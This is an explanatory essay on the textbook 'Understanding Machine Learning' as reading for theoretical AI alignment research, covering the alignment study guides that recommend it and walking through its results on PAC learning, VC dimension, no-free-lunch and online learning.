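# Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's "Understanding Machine Learning" as a study text for AI alignment

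## What the book is and which alignment guides recommend it

*Understanding Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is a textbook on the mathematics of learning from data. When it came out, Shalev-Shwartz was an associate professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Ben-David a professor at the University of Waterloo. They ask what it means for a program to learn, how much data and computing time learning takes, and when it is impossible. The book does not cover AI safety. Some people who want to do theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, read it because two of that field's study guides recommend it.

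The two guides serve related lines of work. Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goal-directed agents are and how to make them reliable. Typical problems are how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and what it should believe about mathematical facts it has no time to work out. The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is Vanessa Kosoy's programme to formalize intelligence and alignment using learning theory. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes a hypothetical protocol for an AI system that would reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

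### Origin and contents

The book grew out of introductory machine learning courses that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David taught. The first draft came from the lecture notes for Shalev-Shwartz's course at the Hebrew University between 2010 and 2013. A reading club in Jerusalem then went through the manuscript line by line. Amit Daniely contributed one of the advanced chapters.

The authors keep a copy of *Understanding Machine Learning* online, free for personal use. Its text is almost the same as the printed edition's, but the page numbers differ. Chapter 2, for example, begins on page 33 online and page 13 in print. The section numbers match, so they are the safer way to refer to a passage.

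Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David assume the reader is comfortable with basic probability, linear algebra, analysis and algorithms. They wrote the first three parts for first-year graduate students in computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and think undergraduates with the right background can follow them too. Many of the proofs rely on inequalities that limit how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value, and an appendix collects these inequalities.

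After an introductory chapter come thirty more, in four parts:

- Part I, "Foundations" (chapters 2 to 8), gives a mathematical definition of learning, works out how much data it requires, and ends with the question of computing time.
- Part II, "From Theory to Algorithms" (chapters 9 to 20), covers methods that people use in practice, among them linear predictors, boosting, stochastic gradient descent, support vector machines and decision trees, with a single chapter on neural networks.
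- Part III, "Additional Learning Models" (chapters 21 to 25), starts with online learning, in which the learner predicts in rounds, and goes on to clustering, dimensionality reduction, generative models and the choice of features.
- Part IV, "Advanced Theory" (chapters 26 to 31), contains sharper tools for bounding error and the full proof of the main theorem of Part I.

### The vocabulary, with papayas

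Chapter 2 opens with the example of a newcomer to a small Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict which papayas in the market will taste good. She uses two features, colour (from dark green through orange and red to dark brown) and softness (from rock hard to mushy). She tastes some papayas and must find a rule for predicting whether the others will taste good.

The *domain* is the set of all possible papayas, each described by its colour and softness. The *labels* are the two verdicts, tasty (1) and not tasty (0). The *training set* consists of the papayas already tasted, with their labels. A *prediction rule*, or *hypothesis*, assigns a label to every papaya in the domain.

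The authors next assume that papayas come from some probability distribution D over the domain, reflecting what grows on the island, and that some function f labels them correctly. The learner knows neither D nor f. Under the *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed"), every papaya in the training set comes independently from D. The papayas on which she later tests her rule also come from D. A change of season or supplier would violate this second condition and invalidate any guarantee that depends on it.

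There are now two ways to measure how bad a rule h is. Its *true error* is the probability that it mislabels a fresh papaya:

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x is a random papaya from D.

Its *empirical error* is the share of the m papayas in the training set S that it mislabels:

L_S(h) = (number of training papayas with h(x_i) ≠ y_i) / m.

The aim of learning is a low true error, but the learner can compute only the empirical error. Much of the theory in the book concerns the gap between them.

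Chapter 3 loosens this set-up in two ways. It replaces the function f with a joint distribution over papayas and labels, because two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. It also introduces a *loss* function, which measures how bad a prediction is. For papayas, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For predicting a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, a natural choice is the squared difference between the predicted and actual weights. True error then becomes the expected loss on a fresh example, and empirical error becomes the average loss on the training set. Both quantities are also called "risk", which is why the book's central learning rule is named empirical risk minimization.

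*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) chooses the prediction rule with the lowest empirical error, which is the error on the training set. If the choice of rule is unrestricted, ERM can fail badly. Suppose that papayas are spread evenly over a square of area 2 in the colour-softness plane, and that the tasty ones are exactly those inside a smaller square of area 1. Consider a rule that repeats the known label for any papaya identical to one in the training set and answers "not tasty" for everything else. Its empirical error is zero, so ERM may well select it. But a new papaya almost never matches one in the training set exactly, so the rule rejects practically every new papaya, including the tasty ones. Its true error is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. An earlier example of this failure, called overfitting, is the spam filter in chapter 1, which memorizes every message a user has marked as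 spam but cannot classify new messages.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's remedy is to restrict the learning algorithm to a *hypothesis class*, a set of prediction rules fixed before it sees the data. For papayas, the class might be all rules of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two", which are rectangles in the plane. ERM within this class cannot select the memorizing rule. However, the class may contain no good rule if tasty papayas do not fill anything like a rectangle.

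Choosing a class is therefore a way of putting prior knowledge into the learner. The introductory chapter illustrates this with rats, which learn to avoid an unfamiliar food if they fall ill after eating it. They do not learn to avoid the food if an electric shock follows it instead, even after repeated trials. The authors interpret this as a useful built-in bias, since food can plausibly cause nausea but not shocks. The theorems of Part I quantify how the choice of class affects the number of examples a learner needs.

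### How strongly the guides recommend it

The older recommendation, a mild one, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did much to establish agent foundations as a field. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares covers machine learning in two sentences of a section on basics. He "highly" recommends Andrew Ng's online course for practical familiarity, then suggests Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David "for a more theoretical introduction to ML". He names no chapters, although he does for several other textbooks. Machine learning is also not among the subjects he considers useful to all of MIRI's research areas, which are computation, logic and probability theory. He tells readers to replace or skip any textbook they dislike.

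The first version of the guide, from 2014, did not include the book. MIRI presented that version as the replacement for Louie Helm's earlier list of recommended courses, which had included machine learning. Soares removed it. When a reader asked about the missing computer science, Soares explained that Helm had listed whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while he himself had included only what people directly needed to understand MIRI's active research. The book was added later. The neighbouring entry on statistics mentions a machine learning agenda that MIRI adopted in 2016, so both entries may date from around then.

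Since then, MIRI has twice put a notice at the top of the page warning that the guide has been "only lightly updated since 2015". In March 2019, MIRI recommended starting with "Embedded Agency", an introduction to agent foundations, and a general field guide for alignment research, and consulting the guide's own references afterwards. For problems to work on, it suggested Scott Garrabrant's exercises on fixed point theorems. In June 2022, it recommended the field guide again to newcomers, along with an essay on becoming an independent researcher and a collection of conversations from late 2021. None of these is a text on learning theory. The guide has still led readers to the book, including Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts, also called *Understanding Machine Learning*, as he worked through it.

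Kosoy's recommendation carries more weight than a line in a long list of basics, because she named only four background works. A user of the forum LessWrong had asked whether MIRI's guide was up to date and sufficient for the institute's newer research directions. The question mentions finite factored sets, a framework that Garrabrant published in 2021, so the exchange probably dates from that year or soon after. Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, replied that the list was a best guess at the best textbook on every subject and that he had read basically none of the books. Kosoy answered only for her own programme. Besides *Understanding Machine Learning*, she named Goldreich on computational complexity, Durrett on probability, and a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi of bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose.

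Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) is much longer, with more than thirty items from category theory to reinforcement learning. It includes the book under a slightly wrong title, "Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms", with the note "especially part I and chapter 21". Chapter 21 covers online learning and drops the i.i.d. assumption. The recommended chapters take up a little over 90 printed pages, about a quarter of the book. The list puts the book next to an older textbook on the same theory, by Kearns and Vazirani.

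When Kosoy published the list, she wrote that many entries might not be the best sources and that she had not read all of them cover to cover. She did not say which entries she meant, so it is hard to know whether the caveat applies to this book.

Her later use of the list is better evidence. When it came up for LessWrong's annual review of past posts, she was puzzled that anyone thought it belonged there and called it just a self-study list. But she added that she keeps it more or less up to date and still uses it with her scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Kosoy's *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024), which she recorded with one group of those scholars, complement the list. An online course on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers followed in 2025.

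### Whether it is a prerequisite

"Prerequisite" is too strong a word for this book. Soares applied roughly that standard in 2014, and no machine learning textbook met it.

For the LTA, the clearest evidence is Kosoy's January 2026 call for applicants to mentor in the summer fellowship of PIBBSS, an organization that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. She required a strong background in mathematics and research experience that included proving original theorems of some difficulty. She considered academic writing experience highly desirable. She expected the typical applicant to be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, but required no formal credentials. She gave only "bonus points" for familiarity with the fields on her reading list.

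The list, together with the video lectures, was instead meant to teach the people Kosoy accepted. Applicants had to have proved something new, so a mathematician who had never opened Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David could apply and learn the theory afterwards, while reading the whole book would not be enough to qualify. For readers who have not yet proved anything new, the book is useful partly as practice with proofs, and they will get little of that practice from reading alone.

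### A guide that leaves it out

John Wentworth does theoretical alignment research, but his *Study Guide* (2021) for people who hope to work on agency and alignment includes neither the book nor learning theory as a subject. For machine learning, he recommends a course in which students build as much as possible from scratch, because he thinks most of the value comes from understanding what happens inside the systems. He also suggests a course from before deep learning took off, such as the Andrew Ng lectures he used himself, because students then had to do by hand much of the mathematics that software now does.

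Wentworth recommends other sources more strongly. He knows of no substitute for Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and considers chapters 1 to 4 and 20 the bare minimum. He also praises Stephen Boyd's lectures on convex optimization. He generally advises breadth over depth, because one or two exposures to a subject give a student its basic questions and tools, and further study has diminishing returns. He even advises skipping the core university courses in analysis, one of the four subjects Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David expect their readers to be comfortable with.

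In the discussion under the guide, a reader asked about computational learning theory. The respondent replied that, to their knowledge, the field had never produced a practically useful result and mostly proved things with no bearing on learning in the real world, but allowed that this might reflect their own ignorance. If the complaint is right, it counts heavily against the book for anyone who hopes to predict how a particular trained system will behave. It matters less for Kosoy's programme, which needs precise definitions of successful learning that can be extended to agents. Such definitions can be useful even when the error bounds that come with them are too loose to be informative about a working system.

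## How much data is enough: the theorems of Part I

The newcomer cannot be certain of finding a good rule, however many papayas she tastes. Every papaya she picks might taste bad even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, and no finite sample reveals every detail of the distribution D. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore include two parameters in their definition of learning. The first, ε, is the error the learner will tolerate, and the second, δ, is the acceptable probability of ending up with a rule whose error exceeds ε.

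A hypothesis class H is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learning algorithm, given enough i.i.d. examples, returns a rule with true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1. A single number of examples, m_H(ε, δ), must be enough for every distribution D and labelling function f for which some rule in H is perfect. The case where such a rule exists is called *realizable*. The smallest number that is enough is the *sample complexity* of the class. It does not depend on D, so the newcomer can work out how many papayas to taste before she knows anything about the island.

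### Finite classes

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show in chapter 2 that ERM learns every finite class H in the realizable case. To prove this, they call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. Since some rule in H is perfect, ERM always returns a rule that makes no mistakes on the training set. It can fail only if a bad rule also makes no mistakes there.

A bad rule labels one fresh example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad rules. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

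m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For a class of 10,000 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 138.2, so 139 examples are enough. The probability that a given rule with error above 0.1 fits all 139 examples is below one in a million, so the chance that any such rule in the class does is below 1%. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so a class of 100 million rules needs no more than 231.

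This bound holds for any distribution, but applying it requires good reason to believe that the class contains a perfect rule. That is doubtful for papayas, since colour and softness may not determine taste.

### When no rule is perfect

The *agnostic* case does not assume that a perfect rule exists, so the error target is relative instead of absolute. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the learner's rule must be within ε of the lowest true error in the class.

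The earlier proof no longer works, since even the best rule may now make mistakes on the training set. The book instead uses *uniform convergence*. A class has this property if, for a large enough sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical errors of all rules in the class are simultaneously within ε of their true errors. The required sample size must again be the same for every D.

Suppose a sample brings all these pairs of errors within ε/2 of each other. Let h_S be the rule that ERM returns and h any other rule in the class. Then

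L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h) + ε.

The first and third steps hold because the two errors are close. The second holds because h_S, the output of ERM, has the lowest empirical error in the class. So uniform convergence is enough for agnostic learning.

It remains to find the sample size. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its empirical error on m examples differs from its true error by more than ε. That probability is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The union bound multiplies this by |H|, so uniform convergence needs at most ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples. Replacing ε by ε/2, as the chain of inequalities requires, gives the agnostic bound:

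m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For the same 10,000 rules, ε and δ, the agnostic bound is 2,902 examples, compared with 139 in the realizable case. A single mistake eliminates a rule in the realizable case, but an agnostic learner may have to tell a rule that is wrong 20% of the time from one that is wrong 30% of the time, which takes many more observations. Halving ε roughly doubles the realizable bound and quadruples the agnostic one.

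The two bounds are easy to mix up. In his first post on the book, Rafael Harth compares the rule that ERM returns with the best rule in the class, which is the agnostic setting, but he uses the realizable formula and gets 139 examples. He then considers all programs of up to 10,000 bits, with ε = 0.01 and very high confidence, and estimates that this requires around a million examples. The agnostic bound gives about 139 million. Harth remarks that a million examples are often within reach, which is much less plausible for 139 million. The correction doesn't affect his other point, that nobody could search through so many programs.

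Both formulas are upper bounds, so fewer examples may be enough. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2023), notes that theorists get faster rates by making further assumptions about the distribution. He also warns that people often misread the guarantee, which describes, before anyone draws the sample, how a method will probably perform. Once the newcomer has tasted her 2,902 papayas and settled on a rule, she can say that a reliable method produced it, but not that this rule has a 99% chance of being nearly the best.

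### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* of chapter 5 shows that we can't dispense with prior knowledge by putting every possible rule into the class, even though large classes need so little extra data. For any learning algorithm for labelling points 0 or 1, and any training set size m smaller than half the number of points in the domain, there is a distribution D on which the algorithm has probability at least 1/7 of returning a rule with a true error of at least 1/8. Yet some rule has a true error of zero on the same D.

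To prove it, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take 2m equally likely points and consider every possible way of labelling them. A training set of m examples leaves at least half of the points unseen. For any unseen point, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that point. Both produce the same training set, so the algorithm gives the same answer at that point for both and is wrong for one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it gets half of the unseen points wrong, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an expected error of at least 1/4. Because error cannot exceed 1, the error for that labelling must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

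These constants can be improved. In *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, Harth explains that the expected error approaches 1/2, the error of blind guessing, if the domain is much larger than the training set.

Some readers have drawn a far more sceptical conclusion from results of this kind. David Wolpert, the computer scientist who proved the earliest of them, held that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reply with an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction method is entirely right in one, entirely wrong in another, and partly right in the other six, with an average error of 1/2. But this average treats all eight histories as equally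 likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because earlier mornings then carry no information about later ones.

They also distinguish algorithms that take only data from those, like ERM, that take data and a hypothesis class. No single class works for every task, but for any learnable class there is good reason to minimize empirical error rather than maximize it. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs assumptions suited to its task, not that all assumptions or methods are equally good.

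Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true error of an ERM rule into two parts. The *approximation error* is the lowest true error of any rule in the class, and more data cannot reduce it. The *estimation error* is the rest. A richer class tends to lower the approximation error but raise the estimation error. The sample-size bounds in Part I limit only the estimation error, so a learner can meet its PAC guarantee and still be wrong half the time if no rule in the class does better.

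### Measuring a class by what it can label

The number of rules in a class is a poor measure of how much data is needed to learn it. The colour-softness plane contains infinitely many rectangles, so the finite-class bounds do not apply to them directly. They do apply if a computer stores each of a rectangle's four boundaries as a number of, say, 64 bits, because there are then at most 2^256 rectangles. In the realizable case, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound is then 1,821 examples. But an exercise in chapter 2 leads the reader to a direct proof that 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples are enough. For the same ε and δ, that is 240 examples, regardless of how the computer stores the boundaries.

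Chapter 6 supplies a better measure. A class *shatters* a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If there is no largest set, the VC dimension is infinite. To show that it equals d, one must find some set of d points that the class shatters and prove that it shatters no set of d + 1 points. Three examples from the chapter show how this works:

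- *Thresholds* on a line label a point 1 if it lies to the left of some cut-off and 0 otherwise. They can give a single point either label. Given two points, they cannot label the left one 0 and the right one 1. The VC dimension is 1.
- *Intervals* label a point 1 if it lies between two ends. They can label two points in all four ways. Given three points, they cannot label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0, because an interval that contains the outer points contains the middle one too. The VC dimension is 2.
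- *Rectangles* with horizontal and vertical sides shatter four points arranged in a diamond. For any five points, pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest, and label them 1. Any rectangle containing these also contains whatever is left over, so no rectangle can label a remaining point 0. The VC dimension is 4.

In each case, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not a general rule. A class of sine waves with a single parameter, the frequency, can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

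The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* applies to rules that label points 0 or 1, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. A class of such rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Finite VC dimension is also equivalent to agnostic PAC learnability, uniform convergence, and the success of ERM in both the realizable and the agnostic case.

One direction follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. If a class shatters a set of 2m points, the labels on half of them give no information about the rest, so m examples are too few. If the VC dimension is infinite, this holds for every m. The other direction depends on Sauer's lemma. If the VC dimension is d, the number of ways the class can label m points grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 points, but rectangles can produce at most 4.1 million of them. So on any given sample,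 an infinite class with finite VC dimension behaves like a finite class of moderate size, and an argument similar to the one for finite classes works.

The quantitative version gives the sample complexity up to constant factors C₁ and C₂, which are the same for all classes. With VC dimension d, the agnostic sample complexity lies between

C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² and C₂ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

In the realizable case, it lies between

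C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε and C₂ (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The simpler proof in chapter 6 gives a much weaker bound, in which the number of examples grows faster than 1/δ² rather than with ln(1/δ). The proof of the sharper bound is in chapter 28.

The theorem and its proof contain some small errors, though correcting them doesn't change what the theorem is for. Tim van Erven (2021), in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for 'Understanding Machine Learning'*, points out that both versions of the theorem need a VC dimension of at least 1, and that the term ln(1/δ) should be ln(e/δ). As δ approaches 1, ln(1/δ) goes to zero but the true bounds do not, so no constant factor can make up the difference. Theorem 6.11, the main step in the proof, lacks the words "for all h", so a reader could take it for a statement about one rule, when the difficulty is to control every rule at once.

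The fundamental theorem shows which classes are learnable and how the data requirement scales. Doubling d roughly doubles the requirement when d is large compared with ln(1/δ). But the theorem leaves C₁ and C₂ unspecified, so it does not give a number of examples. Sterkenburg stresses that it also doesn't help in choosing a class that contains a good rule, and he acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain how well deep neural networks perform on new data. The equivalence does not extend to every kind of learning problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention some in which learning is possible without uniform convergence, and others in which ERM fails but a different method succeeds.

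### Preferring short descriptions

Chapter 7 relaxes the requirement that one sample size work for every rule in the class. One example is the class of rules that label a point on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree n have VC dimension n + 1, so the class of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. But it is *nonuniformly learnable*, which means that the number of examples needed may depend on the rule the learner is compared with. As Harth explains in *Understanding Machine Learning (III)*, a learner needs few examples to do about as well as a simple polynomial but may need very many to match one of degree 50.

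A class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of agnostic PAC learnable classes. The second half of the book's proof has a gap, because it establishes learnability for only one choice of ε and δ. Van Erven closes the gap using an earlier corollary of the no-free-lunch theorem.

*Structural risk minimization* achieves nonuniform learning. The learner gives each class in the sequence a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allots the class that fraction of δ, the allowed failure probability. Classes with smaller weights get a smaller share of δ and so a looser error bound. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest sum of empirical error and error bound.

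*Minimum description length* is a special case in which every rule forms a class of its own. The learner fixes a language that describes each rule as a string of bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. A rule h with a description of |h| bits gets the weight 2^(−|h|), and weights of this form never add up to more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

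L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

Suppose a 100-bit rule is wrong on 5% of the training set and a 1,000-bit rule on 2%, with δ = 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the bound on true error is 12.3% for the short rule and 24.4% for the long one, so the learner chooses the short rule. With a million examples, the bounds are 5.7% and 4.2%, so it chooses the long one.

*Understanding Machine Learning* presents this as one possible justification of Occam's razor, the principle that shorter explanations are more likely to be right, but also raises an objection. A different language could describe the long rule in 3 bits and the short rule in 100,000, which would reverse the preference. The book answers that generalization depends on the learner committing to a language before seeing the data, not on anything inherent in short rules. This commitment fixes how a limited total weight is divided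 among the rules.

Sterkenburg takes the objection further. A small class of rules with very long descriptions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of rules with short ones, so the mathematics does not favour simple rules as such. He thinks it does support preferring simple classes, meaning those with a low VC dimension, as far as prior knowledge allows. The description-length bound therefore holds for any language fixed in advance, but it is not evidence that the world is simple in that language.

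Chapter 7 also covers an even weaker notion, *consistency*, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution as well. A learner that only memorizes its examples is consistent on any domain whose points can be listed in a sequence. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, in which the bad distribution is chosen after the training set size is fixed. For consistency, the distribution is fixed first, and the learner can then have as many examples as it needs. The authors conclude that consistency is a very weak requirement, since it gives no advance bound on that number.

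### Few examples, too much computation

The theorems up to the end of chapter 7 leave open how much computation learning requires. The class of all C++ programs of up to 1,000 bits, for example, probably contains useful rules for many tasks, and learning it takes a manageable number of examples. But the obvious way to carry out ERM is to test all of the roughly 2^1000 candidates, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Harth also notes in *Understanding Machine Learning (II)* that the fundamental theorem has no bearing on runtime.

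Chapter 8 measures how computing time grows with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, such as the number of features. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in these quantities. The authors also limit the time the finished rule may take to label a new example. Otherwise, a learner could store the data and postpone all the computation until there is an example to label.

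By this standard, the realizable and agnostic cases differ much more. Finding a rectangle that fits the data perfectly is easy, since the learner can draw the smallest one around the positive examples. If no rectangle fits perfectly, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard as the number of features grows, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An efficient method does exist when the number of features is fixed, as in the papaya example, which has two features.

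Even in the realizable case, ERM can be computationally hard. The book's example is the class of *3-term DNF* formulas over n yes-or-no features. These formulas have the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each term is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "feature 1 is on and feature 4 is off". There are at most 3^(3n) of them, so with 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound is only 3,342 examples. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class if it has to return a 3-term DNF formula, unless RP = NP, another equality that most computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that such an algorithm could solve the notoriously hard problem of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match.

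The learner can avoid this problem by returning a rule from a larger class. Any 3-term DNF formula is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w", where u comes from the first term, v from the second and w from the third. If every such triple counts as a new feature, the formula becomes a plain conjunction over (2n)³ features. Conjunctions are easy to learn in the realizable case. The learner starts with every possible condition and deletes those that some positive example violates.

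This saves computing time but requires more data. With 100 original features there are 8 million new ones, and the finite-class bound rises from 3,342 examples to about 88 million for conjunctions over the new features. Both figures are upper bounds, but they show how much more data may be needed.

The example shows that a class may be efficiently learnable even though ERM over it is not feasible. Changing the class does not always help, however. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some classes can be learned from a moderate number of examples, but not by any efficient algorithm. The authors construct one from functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Anyone can generate labelled examples of the reverse function by computing the original forwards, so an efficient learner for this class could break the encryption.

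## From chapter 21 to agents: learning without a fixed distribution

All the guarantees of Part I depend on the i.i.d. assumption. In the comments on Rafael Harth's first post about the book, a reader called this assumption "silent" and hopelessly idealized. The reader argued that the variables in organisms, stock markets and traffic are all entangled, and that a model fitted to past data can fail in a situation the data never contained. Harth replied that the assumption is a formal part of the model, so the theorems might be irrelevant to the real world but are not untrue. He had never used machine learning in practice and did not feel qualified to judge how realistic the assumption is, but he added a caveat to his post.

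The objection is wrong about correlations within a single example, such as between a papaya's colour and its softness. These do no harm, because D can be any distribution over whole examples. The i.i.d. assumption fails when examples depend on one another or when D changes. Redefining what counts as an example sometimes helps. Another commenter pointed out that video classification fits the assumption if each example is a whole video instead of a single frame. This rarely works for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

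### Predicting in rounds

Chapter 21 drops the assumption that examples come from a fixed distribution. In *online learning*, the newcomer makes predictions from the start instead of first tasting a batch of papayas and settling on a rule. In each round, she looks at one papaya, predicts whether it is tasty, bites into it, and uses the result to improve her later predictions. The papayas may come in a fixed order, at random, or from an adversary who adapts to her behaviour, as spammers adapt to filters. True error is undefined without a distribution D, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count her mistakes instead.

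An unrestricted adversary could make every prediction wrong by always answering the opposite of what the learner predicted. In the realizable case, the answers must agree with some rule in the hypothesis class H, but the adversary can choose the rule and the papayas.

In Part I, any rule that fitted the data would do. Here that strategy can be very costly, because each mistake may eliminate only one rule. With 10,000 rules, the learner could make 9,999 mistakes. The *Halving* algorithm instead takes a majority vote among all the rules that fit the answers so far. When the vote is wrong, at least half of these rules were wrong, and the algorithm discards them. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M rules remain. The correct rule always survives, so

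M ≤ log₂|H|.

For 10,000 rules, that is at most 13 mistakes, however long the sequence.

A mistake bound also gives a guarantee for i.i.d. data. In an exercise at the end of the chapter, the learner runs an online algorithm on T random examples, then picks at random one of the T prediction rules it used. The expected true error of that rule is at most the mistake bound divided by T. With a bound of 13 mistakes and 1,000 papayas, the expected error is at most 1.3%.

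Halving's bound gives no guarantee for infinite classes, so the chapter introduces the *Littlestone dimension*. The adversary can plan a series of questions in advance, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. The Littlestone dimension is the length of the longest plan for which every possible series of answers fits some rule in H. With such a plan, the adversary can declare every prediction wrong and still be consistent with some rule, so no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than this number. A variant of Halving never makes more mistakes than this. It predicts the label whose surviving rules have the larger Littlestone dimension, rather than the label with more surviving rules.

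The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because the adversary can ask about the points of a shattered set one by one. But it can be much larger, as thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 show. They have VC dimension 1, so they are easy to learn from i.i.d. examples. Online, the adversary first asks about 1/2. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary answers 1, which puts the cut-off to the right of 1/2, and then asks about 3/4. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0 and then asks about 1/4. After 20 rounds of this, the learner has made 20 mistakes and the cut-off can still lie anywhere in an interval about a millionth wide. The adversary can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

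Random points rarely fall in the narrow gap where the cut-off is still uncertain, but the adversary puts every point there. However, the example depends on infinite precision. If a computer stores the cut-off as a 64-bit number, the class is finite and Halving makes at most 64 mistakes.

### Weighted-Majority

If no rule in the class is perfect, the online learner aims for low *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

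A deterministic learner cannot achieve this even with two rules, "always tasty" and "never tasty". An adversary who contradicts every prediction causes T mistakes in T rounds, while the better of the two rules makes at most T/2. This result is due to Thomas Cover, and the book avoids it by letting the learner randomize. The adversary may know the learner's method but must fix each answer before seeing the coin flip.

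The *Weighted-Majority* algorithm receives advice from each of d "experts" in every round. An expert can be a rule from a finite hypothesis class.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Observe what every expert's advice would have cost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × cost), where η = √(2 ln(d)/T), and go on to the next round.

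If T is greater than 2 ln(d), the learner's expected regret is at most

√(2 ln(d) T).

The proof uses bounds on the total weight of the experts, which starts at d. Each round lowers the logarithm of this total by at least η times the learner's expected cost, minus η²/2, so the total shrinks quickly when the learner's cost is high. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL*) if that expert's total cost is L*. Therefore, if L is the learner's total expected cost over T rounds, L − L* ≤ ln(d)/η + ηT/2. The chosen η minimizes the right-hand side.

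With 10,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so an expert loses about 4% of its weight with each mistake. The learner makes at most about 429 more mistakes, in expectation, than the best expert. If that expert is wrong 2,000 times, the learner's expected total is at most about 2,429. Over a million rounds, the bound on extra mistakes rises to about 4,292, but the bound per hundred rounds falls from 4.3 to 0.43. These bounds require no assumption about where the papayas come from.

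To set η, the learner must know T in advance. If it doesn't, it can restart the algorithm after periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4. For infinite classes, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David build a suitable finite set of experts and get a regret bound of √(2 D ln(eT) T), where D is the Littlestone dimension. No algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times √(DT), so whether a class is learnable in this setting depends on whether its Littlestone dimension is finite, just as learnability in Part I depends on whether the VC dimension is finite.

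### Bandits, changing states and traps

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David go no further towards agents than chapter 21. The next readings on Kosoy's list are other books and papers, which drop two of that chapter's simplifying assumptions.

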